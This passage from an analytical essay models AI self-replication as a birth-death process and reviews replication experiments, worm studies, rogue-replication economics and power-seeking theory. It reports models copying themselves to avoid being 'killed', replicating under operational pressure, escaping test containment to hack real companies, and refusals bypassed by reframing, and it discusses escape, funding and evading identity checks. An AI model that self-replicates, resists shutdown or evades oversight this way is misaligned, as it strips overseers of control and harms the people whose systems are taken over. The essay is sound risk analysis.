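Removal rates also change as defenders learn. Kendall's 1948 paper *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* works out what happens when both rates vary. If the birth rate is constant and the death rate rises steadily from zero, the expected population follows a bell curve and extinction is certain. Suppose the leaked system still copies itself at 0.23 per day and defenders raise the daily removal rate by 0.01 every day. The expected population peaks at about 14 copies after 23 days. If the defenders learn a fifth as fast, the population still dies out, but its expected size first peaks at roughly 600,000 copies after 115 days.

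Copies could also learn, which would raise *b* or lower *d*. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith point out that a pathogen can adapt and become more transmissible, so an infection that always dies out now may not in future.

The 89 per cent figure for ten releases assumes that they are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for careless builders. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and common model versions can make AI agents fail in clusters. If ten leaks involved the same model and the same security flaw, one patch might stop them all. In the extreme case where all ten persist or fail together, the chance that any persists is 20 per cent, the same as for one. But shared causes can also make things worse. A flaw in a widely used safety method could produce several leaks in the same week, and if the copies found each other, they might together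 exceed a critical size that no single leak would have reached.

Finally, hosts differ in how many others they infect. In the birth-death model, a disease with *R* = 3 has a 67 per cent chance of persisting after a single case. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts the chance at only 24 per cent when spreading is as uneven as it probably was for the first SARS virus. Most cases infected few people or none, so the chain of infection usually ended early. An AI model that needs powerful chips would probably spread unevenly too, since one badly guarded data centre could run thousands of copies, while most office computers could not run any. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) similarly reports that a few agents did most of the spreading in simulated networks of AI agents. It suggests screening the output of the most widely read agents.

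Uneven spreading makes a single leak less likely to establish itself, but the leaks that do succeed grow more suddenly. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can then occur even when *R* is below 1. In simulations of new coronavirus variants, *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor* found that variants often died out when they started from one case, but rarely when they started from 100. A leaked system that reached a large data centre early could go from a few copies to many in one step, getting past the stage when extinction is common.

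### Persistence is not yet catastrophe

All these formulas count copies, but a population can persist without doing much harm. Thompson and colleagues make this point about epidemics with the example of a disease with *R* = 2 that enters a town of 1,000 people, where recovery brings immunity. The standard formula gives a 50 per cent chance of a major epidemic. Yet if the town has 250 hospital beds, its chance of running out is practically zero, because too few people are ill at the same time.

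The harm from a leaked AI system depends on what its copies do. A population of 200,000 that only used stolen computing power to keep itself running would be an expensive crime, but a much smaller one that could design a pathogen might be far worse. The third premise of the proliferation argument, that one misaligned AGI is enough for catastrophe, therefore requires both *R* above 1 and copies that can do irreversible damage and choose to do it.

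A replicator doesn't have to persist to cause harm, either. Like the Morris worm, Slammer had no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

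## Experiments on AI systems copying themselves

In the birth-death model, an AI system's copying rate, *b*, is zero until the system can complete every step of copying itself. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how many of those steps AI systems can complete.

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. To replicate, the agent has to gain control of a second computer, copy its weights there, install the software that runs a model, and start the copy with a harness and instructions of its own. If any step fails, the result is at most a large file on the second computer's disk. Experimenters have usually done some of these steps for the agent in advance, so readers need to know which ones to interpret a success rate.

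### The first tests, 2023 to 2025

Kinniment and colleagues, at the organisation now called METR, published the best-known early tests in 2023 as *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They gave four simple agents 12 tasks like those an escaped model would need to complete. The agents finished only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the others. The team warned that its tests could not rule out that near-future models would be able to replicate themselves.

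In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could make running copies of themselves. They gave the agents direct access to the machine where the copy would run, which removed a large part of the task, breaking into another computer. They used two open-weight models, one from Meta with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 72 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Meta's model produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. Google and OpenAI had tested their own models not long before and thought self-replicating AI was still far off. But the Fudan agents needed only the fairly ordinary skills of a junior system administrator, such as copying files, writing short scripts and dealing with error messages.

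The Fudan group tested 32 models in a follow-up study in 2025. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of them replicated when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", and some of those had only about 14 billion parameters. In other experiments that Wired describes, Pan found that with a little prompting, models would hack into remote computers and copy themselves there to get more resources.

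Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the components of self-replication separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, extracting model weights from where they are stored, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there long term. They concluded that the leading models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. UK AISI found the models strong at tasks such as navigating cloud providers' websites, and weak at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. One of the hardest tasks, "Recursive Replication", comes close to von Neumann's standard because the agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and those copies have to be able to do the same.

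The best model in the RepliBench tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts at a task would pass it about half the time. This scoring is reasonable for an escaped agent that can quietly try again, but too generous for one that sets off an alarm at its first mistake. UK AISI also says that success on every component would not guarantee success at the whole, since an agent has to carry each result forward to the next step without losing track.

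The institute later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It also found that no model in its evaluations had tried to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites both findings.

### Breaking in and then copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from the research group Palisade, describes over 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a second computer before copying an AI system onto it. The target ran a web application with one deliberate flaw of a kind often found in real software. The agent received a single prompt with the name of the target and instructions to break in, find login details and install a full copy of the model and harness. A run counted as a success if the new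 copy answered requests.

The results for five of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task, show where the difficulty was.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Moved the weights across | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
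| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The oldest Claude model broke in every time. Almost all of the Claude models' improvement from 6 to 81 per cent came in the steps after the break-in, which were moving a file of about 119 gigabytes, installing the software and getting the model to respond. OpenAI's models improved from 0 per cent (GPT-5, August 2025) to 33 per cent (GPT-5.4, March 2026). A smaller model is easier to copy, which may partly explain why the 27-billion-parameter Qwen did better than a Qwen more than four times its size. The larger Qwen often failed when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent that was supposed to do the copying.

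The Claude and GPT figures do not measure self-replication in the strict sense, because those agents installed a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, which the agents used through a paid connection. Palisade therefore stored the weights of the larger Qwen model on the starting machine for the agents to install. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor followed a description of a different machine. Opus 4.6 could set up a Qwen in 81 per cent of attempts, but that Qwen would then have to make the next copy itself, and Qwen's success rate is much lower. Palisade treats the 81 per cent as an estimate of what open-weight models could do once they catch up, which seems the right reading.

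The larger Qwen refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, often on the ground that it had no authorisation. Counting refusals as failures reduces its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 15 per cent. Refusals are a weak safeguard against spreading, because Palisade could get round many of them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

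Palisade also tested chains, in which the copies have to make further copies. In one set of runs, attacks on new targets started from machines that agents had already set up. The larger Qwen produced a working copy in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there, passed on the prompt and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. Each machine had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no instructions for exploiting any of them. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This proves that a chain is possible, but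 one run is not enough to estimate how often a chain would succeed.

A population of copies could grow even with a success rate of 6 per cent, because *R* also depends on how many attempts each copy gets. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. These would take around 15 hours at the speed of the four-country chain, so *R* would be above 1 if copies typically lasted longer than that. This assumes an endless supply of equally vulnerable servers with the right chips. The larger Qwen needs two high-end data-centre processors, and the smaller one needs one.

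Palisade concedes most of this. The targets had no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agents did not have to search for victims, and Palisade thinks that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes another expert, Casanova-Mazet, who thought the rise within a year was the new development.

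O'Reilly's point is a good reason not to read the 81 per cent figure as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because Opus 4 faced equally easy targets and nearly always failed. But the improvement was mostly in copying and installing. On a guarded network, a model would first have to break in, and these targets were too easy to show much difference between Claude models in that ability.

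### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents had a known target, but a month later *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that had to find its own way through a network. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, with weaknesses common in corporate networks. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

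On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The copies formed chains about five generations long on average, and seven at most.

Unlike WannaCry and Morris's worm, which used fixed methods, the Toronto worm examined each target, made up a plan of attack and tried something else if the plan failed. It also exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training ended, by reading the published security advisories and working out an attack from them. A worm that turns an advisory into an attack within days would leave most organisations far less time to respond than the two months they had before WannaCry. However, the Toronto worm still needed somebody else to find and publish these three flaws, and defenders could read the same advisories.

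It is hard to say how much of this the model did on its own. Earlier studies had judged models of this size too weak for such work, but Guan and colleagues argue that the models mainly lacked knowledge, which a harness can supply. Their own harness divided each attack into phases, recorded discoveries and gave the model technical guidance when it needed it. That took a lot of human engineering for one purpose, and a model that leaked from a careless builder would not come with such a harness unless somebody had built one. However, Palisade got working copies with general-purpose harnesses, most of them ordinary coding tools, without tuning them for the task.

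The worm's copies also differed in what they could do. On a machine with a suitable processor, the worm installed the model and could reason independently. On a small device it installed only the harness, which sent its questions to another machine on the network that had the model. These smaller copies extended the worm's reach but depended on the full copies, much as a gene drive depends on the cell. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. Still, defenders who found the few powerful machines and deleted the copies there would also disable the smaller copies that relied on them.

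Going from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half, and growth was presumably faster early on, before the easy targets ran out. Nobody on the network was removing copies, so in terms of the birth-death model, the experiment measured something like *b* with *d* set at zero. The same is true of every other experiment described here, so none of them gives a value for *R*.

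The team also made the worm weaker than it could have been by giving it no means of covering its tracks and building in features to limit its spread. A criminal would not impose these limits, so the lack of concealment biases the result in the opposite direction from the lack of defenders. Outside opinion was divided, and Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no cause for panic.

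### Cheap household devices

Few of the world's internet-connected servers have the processors these models need, which limits the population to a small size. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that replicators may soon not need such servers. They think small models could be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes within months. Such a population would double only every few days, but it would have no central point to switch off.

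In one of several separate experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. In another, researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the whole model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

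The divided model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the model produced about 1,000 words an hour. If an agent had to produce 100,000 tokens to break into new devices and set up a copy, it would need about three days, the same as the doubling time assumed in the earlier example. Each working copy would also occupy 15 boxes, so a million vulnerable boxes would hold only about 67,000 copies. The boxes must also keep communicating, because each holds a piece of the model that is lost if the box drops out.

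In the replication test, the researchers connected eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm was instructed to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

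In a smaller finding relevant to adaptation, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones when small models left notes for later copies. The notes pass to the offspring, like the extra machine F in von Neumann's scheme. But a gene drive or a virus depends on chance mutations to adapt, while these models recorded what had worked, without needing any change to their weights.

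The study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, while Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the study as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

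Zhou and Freeman had conceded some of this in the post itself. They call their tests simplified and, because the machines were open to anyone, describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index also records their admission that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation Android devices were too small for it.

The most serious objection is that the model ran on a separate server, since the post is about replicating without a data centre. One experiment showed that a fairly small model can run very slowly on household devices, and another showed that a much more capable model, running elsewhere, can direct a worm. Nobody combined the two, so Kurtzer is right that the study did not show AI replicating on household devices. The objection does not apply to Palisade's Qwen chain, in which every copy ran on the machine it had taken over,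 and applies only partly to the Toronto worm.

The remaining part of the warning is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Given that trend, a small model of that ability would surprise few people. But it would have to run at the speed of the television boxes and get into devices that at least sometimes require a password, and the experiments show little about how well it would do.

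### What people told the models to do

Kurtzer's complaint that the programs were told to spread also applies to many experiments besides Anthropic's. Nearly all the experiments measured capability, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can copy itself has to ask it to try. The table shows what help each model had and what people asked it to do.

| Experiment | Help from the researchers | What people asked for | What it measured |
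|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Separate tasks | Completion of each task | Capability |
| Fudan University, 2025 | Direct access to the target machine | In some prompts, survival | Capability, and partly propensity |
| RepliBench, Black and colleagues | Separate tasks | Completion of each task | Capability |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | A named, weak target with suitable chips | Breaking in and copying | Capability |
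| Guan and colleagues | Planted flaws and a specialised harness | Spreading through the network | Capability |
| Zhou and Freeman | Machines without logins, and a separate server for the controlling model | Spreading to every machine | Capability |

In the Fudan prompts, a person gave the model the aim of staying alive, and the model chose to copy itself to achieve it. This is weaker evidence of propensity than a model copying itself during unrelated work, because users don't normally tell a model to avoid being killed. But it shows that a model may copy itself in response to an instruction that never mentions copying. People could give such an instruction without thinking of copies, for example by telling an agent to keep a service running whatever happens.

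Zhang and colleagues tested something close to that in 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that they gave language models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a system that starts and stops copies of programs across many machines, and put the models under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. Starting another copy is routine on such a system and requires no break-in, so the study is much stronger evidence about the models' inclination to replicate than about their ability to do so. It also concerns copies on machines that the owner had already made available to the agent, and the owner can shut those down.

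The distinction matters because capability is enough for deliberate misuse but not for an accident. A criminal who wants an AI worm will tell the model to spread, and Palisade's researchers think that even people with few resources may soon be able to release one. A careless developer gives no such order, so the kind of accident the proliferation argument describes requires the model to start copying itself for reasons of its own, or because of an instruction that the developer thought harmless. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent shows that a model with such reasons would now meet fewer practical obstacles, but it does not show that models have them.

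### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no public report described an AI model copying its own weights onto a stranger's computer and running there. The Palisade chain crossed the public internet between machines from three commercial providers, but Palisade had rented all of the machines.

The closest case to an escape was an accident during testing. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised three real organisations. One model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Claude did not copy its weights to those systems or anywhere else, and Anthropic could have stopped the model at any time by switching off its own servers. Anthropic called the incident a failure of containment.

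A similar accident in a replication experiment could release a working replicator, much as Morris did in 1988. Guan and colleagues ran their worm in a virtual network, with controls the worm could not reach. They are restricting the code to the research team while their university works out how to vet other researchers who ask for it. Palisade has put its test infrastructure, prompts and set-up scripts online for anyone to use.

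## Obtaining computing power and money without an owner

In the copying experiments, the researchers paid for every computer, including the ones their agents broke into. An escaped system would have no one paying for its computers. It can copy its weights in a few hours at very little cost, but the copy needs chips, electricity and a network connection for as long as it runs. If the payments stop, the copy stops running, although the file may survive on a disk.

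A biological virus carries its genes and some proteins, and the infected cell supplies the ribosomes, raw materials and energy to make more viruses. Animals and plants keep producing suitable cells for their own growth and repair. By contrast, computers that can run a capable AI model are scarce and their owners expect payment, so an escaped system has to rent them, buy them or take them over.

### METR's model of rogue replication

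METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how a population of ownerless AI systems might support itself. First, a model escapes its developer's control, for example because the developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Copies of the model then earn money and spend it on hardware to run more copies. They have to evade the authorities as their numbers grow, and eventually there are enough of them to do serious harm.

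METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. It estimated that AI systems with 5 per cent of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The systems couldn't legally sign contracts, but METR thought shell companies would get them past basic identity checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards, which by METR's estimate made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then used to run AI models. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such systems.

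METR nevertheless decided not to prioritise this scenario. It was unsure whether replicating rogue systems would become an important threat, and it thought general autonomous capabilities were more worth evaluating because they contribute to many other risks. Some researchers add that autonomous replication was always more useful as a benchmark than as a threat scenario. A model that can't keep itself running probably can't do much worse things unaided, so a failed replication test is reassuring even to people who don't expect escaped copies to be the main danger. METR's later work fits this view, since its *Progress Report* (2025) puts autonomous capabilities in the same programme as the automation of AI research.

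### The earnings condition

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) reduces the matter to whether an AI system can steadily earn a dollar an hour when a GPU costs a dollar an hour. If the system can, he expects something like exponential growth. But a copy that earns exactly its rent can only keep itself running, with nothing left to pay for another copy.

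Let *e* be a copy's net earnings per day, after rent and other running costs, and let *c* be the cost of starting another copy, including deposits, false papers and failed attempts. If the copies spend all their profits on new copies, each one starts others at an average daily rate of

*b* = *e*/*c*

People remove each copy at rate *d*, as in the birth-death model, so *R* = *e*/(*c* × *d*). Since 1/*d* is the average time before removal, the population grows only if a typical copy earns the price of a successor before somebody removes it.

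EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table below assumes that a copy needs one H100 and that starting another copy costs $300. The $300 and the table's revenue figures are invented for illustration.

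| Revenue per hour | Rent per hour | Net earnings per day | Doubling time with no removals | Average survival needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2.74 | $6.24 | 33 days | Over 48 days |
| $3 | $3.53 | −$12.72 | None, it runs out of money | Growth impossible |
| $4 | $2.74 | $30.24 | 7 days | Over 10 days |
| $4 | $3.53 | $11.28 | 18 days | Over 27 days |
| $10 | $2.74 | $174.24 | 1.2 days | Over 1.7 days |
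| $10 | $3.53 | $155.28 | 1.3 days | Over 1.9 days |

The growth of a population with thin margins is very sensitive to rents. At $4 an hour in revenue, paying the advertised price instead of the transaction price raises the rent by 29 per cent and slows growth by 63 per cent. The market had moved in renters' favour by late November 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

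Cheap chips would also help the companies that an ownerless system would compete with. These companies run AI agents too, and competition between them should push the price of any lawful service towards the cost of the computing power it uses. A company can sign a long contract for its chips and doesn't have to spend money on hiding. An ownerless system that sold the same service would have little or nothing left after renting computing power, so its profits would probably have to come from fraud or from hardware it hadn't paid for.

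Buying hardware removes the dependence on a rental company but makes growth much slower. If an H100 costs $25,000 and uses $3 of electricity a day, a copy with revenue of $4 an hour needs about nine months to pay for the next H100. Somebody also has to house and repair the machine.

The largest models would not fit on one chip. In an informal estimate from the discussion of Segerie's post, a 10-terabyte model spread over 20 machines, each with eight H100s, might produce about 15,000 tokens a second. Renting those machines at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost about $10,500 a day. If each agent needed 50 tokens a second, the same installation could run 300 agents at once, for about $1.46 an hour each. An escaped population using such a model would need a lot of money to run even one agent, but each extra agent on the same installation would be cheap. So the population may have a critical size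 even without the cooperation between copies that Crawley and Tanaka assume.

The same method gives a rough population from METR's fraud figure. An income of $200 million a year would rent about 8,300 H100s, enough for 52 of these installations and about 15,600 agents. A smaller model would allow many more agents. But that income assumes a 5 per cent share of the market, and returns would diminish as each new copy competed with the others, and with human criminals, for the same victims, while banks and companies learned to check payment requests more carefully.

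### AI systems running businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an AI system can make money by ordinary means. In the first phase, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

In the second phase, newer Claude models had better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and were told to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. On one day the shop took in $408.75, about twice its target. Renting a single H100 that day would have cost a self-supporting copy $66, and renting eight would have cost $526, more than the day's revenue.

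People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and the shopkeeper had to ask a person before buying anything because it had no access to a payment system. People also had to step in when it made bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing January's onion price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like an obliging friend than a trader.

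These were 2025 models with no special training in running a shop. Systems this easy to persuade would not last long among professional criminals, but their successors have more responsibility. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes Andon Market, which opened that April as a controlled experiment. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that by June the company was running shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. Andon Market's AI agent, Luna, advertised jobs, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and hired two full-time workers.

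Luna's employees formally work for a company that people own. An ownerless system could conduct the same interviews, but it would need a front to sign the employment contracts and would have to raise its own starting capital.

### Identity checks

Cloud providers could refuse to rent machines to customers they cannot identify. In the RepliBench tests of 2025, models managed to rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with know-your-customer checks, which banks and some other businesses use to establish who a customer is. Not every provider makes these checks. One participant in the 2024 discussion had just rented three machines, each with eight H100s, without any.

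Other participants suggested ways around stricter checks. An AI system could pay people to set up a sham AI start-up, or to buy graphics cards in shops and pass them on. Luna's recruitment makes such arrangements easier to imagine than they were in 2024. If providers in one country tightened their checks, the business could also move to another country.

A single anonymous customer renting one machine is unremarkable, but a network of unknown start-ups renting thousands of chips would give investigators leads. One sceptic in the discussion thought that authorities would struggle to stop AI systems from committing crimes but could relatively easily stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. Good identity checks might therefore keep the population of ownerless AI systems small without eliminating it.

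### Taking over other people's computers

An AI system that breaks into computers can use them without paying, and AI models have become much better at breaking in. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, built to a reviewed security design with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

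This partly answers the complaint that earlier experiments used easy targets. However, UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended.

Both models are also closed, so to escape, a model would first have to get its own weights out of OpenAI. Open-weight models are only slightly behind on such tasks. UK AISI found that they trailed the leading models on cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this result does not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps in ability.

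An AI that breaks into a server may still be unable to run there, because so few servers have the right processors. It might do better to steal money, or the password to the company's cloud account, and rent chips at the victim's expense. Criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, but the account holder tends to notice when the bill arrives, so the access may not last long.

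### Ownerless systems beside companies and states

An ownerless population might be too small to matter even if it could support itself. Segerie, however, thought researchers were neglecting the danger. He argued that an ownerless model that could adapt and cover its own costs would be almost impossible to eradicate, and that competition among its copies would favour those best at preserving themselves. He gave a 60 per cent chance that full adaptation would trigger a gradual, irreversible loss of human control, though he did not expect the earliest such systems to kill everyone.

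A sceptic who replied to the post doubted that escaped systems could keep up with the models built by leading companies. The escaped systems would always be hiding on the fringes of society, and to stay relevant they would have to improve as quickly as the companies' models with far less computing power. The sceptic accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but thought a system of roughly human ability could not. The sceptic was more worried about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people would meanwhile put to work on purpose, some of them on sensitive tasks such as AI research.

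Those who consider the threat real answered that a population of escaped systems willing to steal could have more computing power than companies that obey the law, and could also steal the companies' new models. The first claim is hard to believe, because the 8,300 chips that $200 million a year would rent are a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands that a large AI company operates. Theft could add more chips, but most of the world's best ones are in large data centres whose operators closely monitor how customers use them. One participant who thought escaped systems would be hard to eliminate still did not expect them to get even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs. Stealing a better model is more plausible, since a thief needs to succeed only once, but the thief would then need enough hardware to run it.

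The escaped systems' share of computing power would matter more if governments slowed AI development. Companies that agreed to pause would stop improving their models, but rogue systems would not be party to the agreement. A sceptic in the discussion expected that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also severely restrict rogue systems. That seems right for systems that need large clusters of data-centre chips, but less so for those that can run on gaming cards scattered across many countries. Another participant agreed that such restrictions would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful AI systems at large could still make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. People who want a treaty instead of a pivotal act therefore have a reason to get it in place before a capable model escapes.

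A small share of the world's chips could also be enough to do great harm, since planning a sabotage campaign probably takes far less computing power than training a model better than the leading companies' models. A population of AIs without an owner would then be dangerous in roughly the way a terrorist group is, because it could do damage without competing with a state.

A misaligned AGI may not need to leave its developer's computers, however. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, running there without permission. Such a system wouldn't need to commit fraud, forge papers or rent servers, because the company has already bought the chips and pays for the electricity. A developer that doesn't check what the system is doing would be a better source of computing power than any cloud provider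 the system could deceive.

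## Acting on its own: goals, planning and evidence of unprompted action

Chips and an income would keep a population of AI copies running. Strategic agency could help that population grow by changing both rates in the birth-death model.

A system that plans ahead could raise its copying rate, *b*, by choosing its targets, for instance by ignoring thousands of office computers in favour of one badly guarded data centre. It could lower its removal rate, *d*, by anticipating countermeasures. Hutchins could stop WannaCry because every copy made the same check before running, and a system that foresaw this would have dropped the check. A system that expects to lose a fight today may also behave well until it expects to win, and people watching it in the meantime would learn little about its aims. Slammer, by contrast, attacked as soon as it started and revealed itself within minutes. A planning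 system could also bargain, perhaps by offering a company useful work or by threatening to publish stolen files unless the company left it running. And it could recruit people to sign contracts, buy hardware or argue for it, much as Andon's AI shopkeeper openly hired staff.

All of this takes both planning skill and a goal that makes the plan worthwhile, and a model could have the skill without the goal.

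### Why most goals might lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess-playing robot whose designers give it the goal of winning at chess but no goal of surviving. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, however, and it can search more moves if it has more computers. Omohundro concluded that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

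Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he is right, almost any mistake in a system's goals could lead it to copy itself, even if its builder gave it no wish to spread, because copying itself would help with most goals.

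Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. An agent's goal is its list of rewards. Each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor *γ*, which is slightly below 1 for a patient agent. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

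POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can get starting from *s*, and E is the average over goals. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

A small example shows why staying on is usually the better choice. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and steer towards any of nine others. If the rewards for the ten states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. A patient agent therefore prefers shutdown for only one goal in ten, or one in *n* + 1 if staying on leads to *n* final states. The general theorem does not need independent draws. Roughly, it applies if the options after shutdown match some of the options available by staying on. Then, for any starting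 distribution of rewards, at least half of the ways of reshuffling it among the states make staying on at least as likely as shutdown to be the best choice.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent always knows which state it is in and always acts optimally, which no trained model does. The example also treats shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, although the world carries on after a machine is switched off and an agent might care what happens then. And "most goals" means most ways of reshuffling the rewards, which is not how developers choose goals. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that many imperfect ways of making decisions have similar tendencies, but Turner has also warned against reading the 2021 theorem as a forecast about trained systems.

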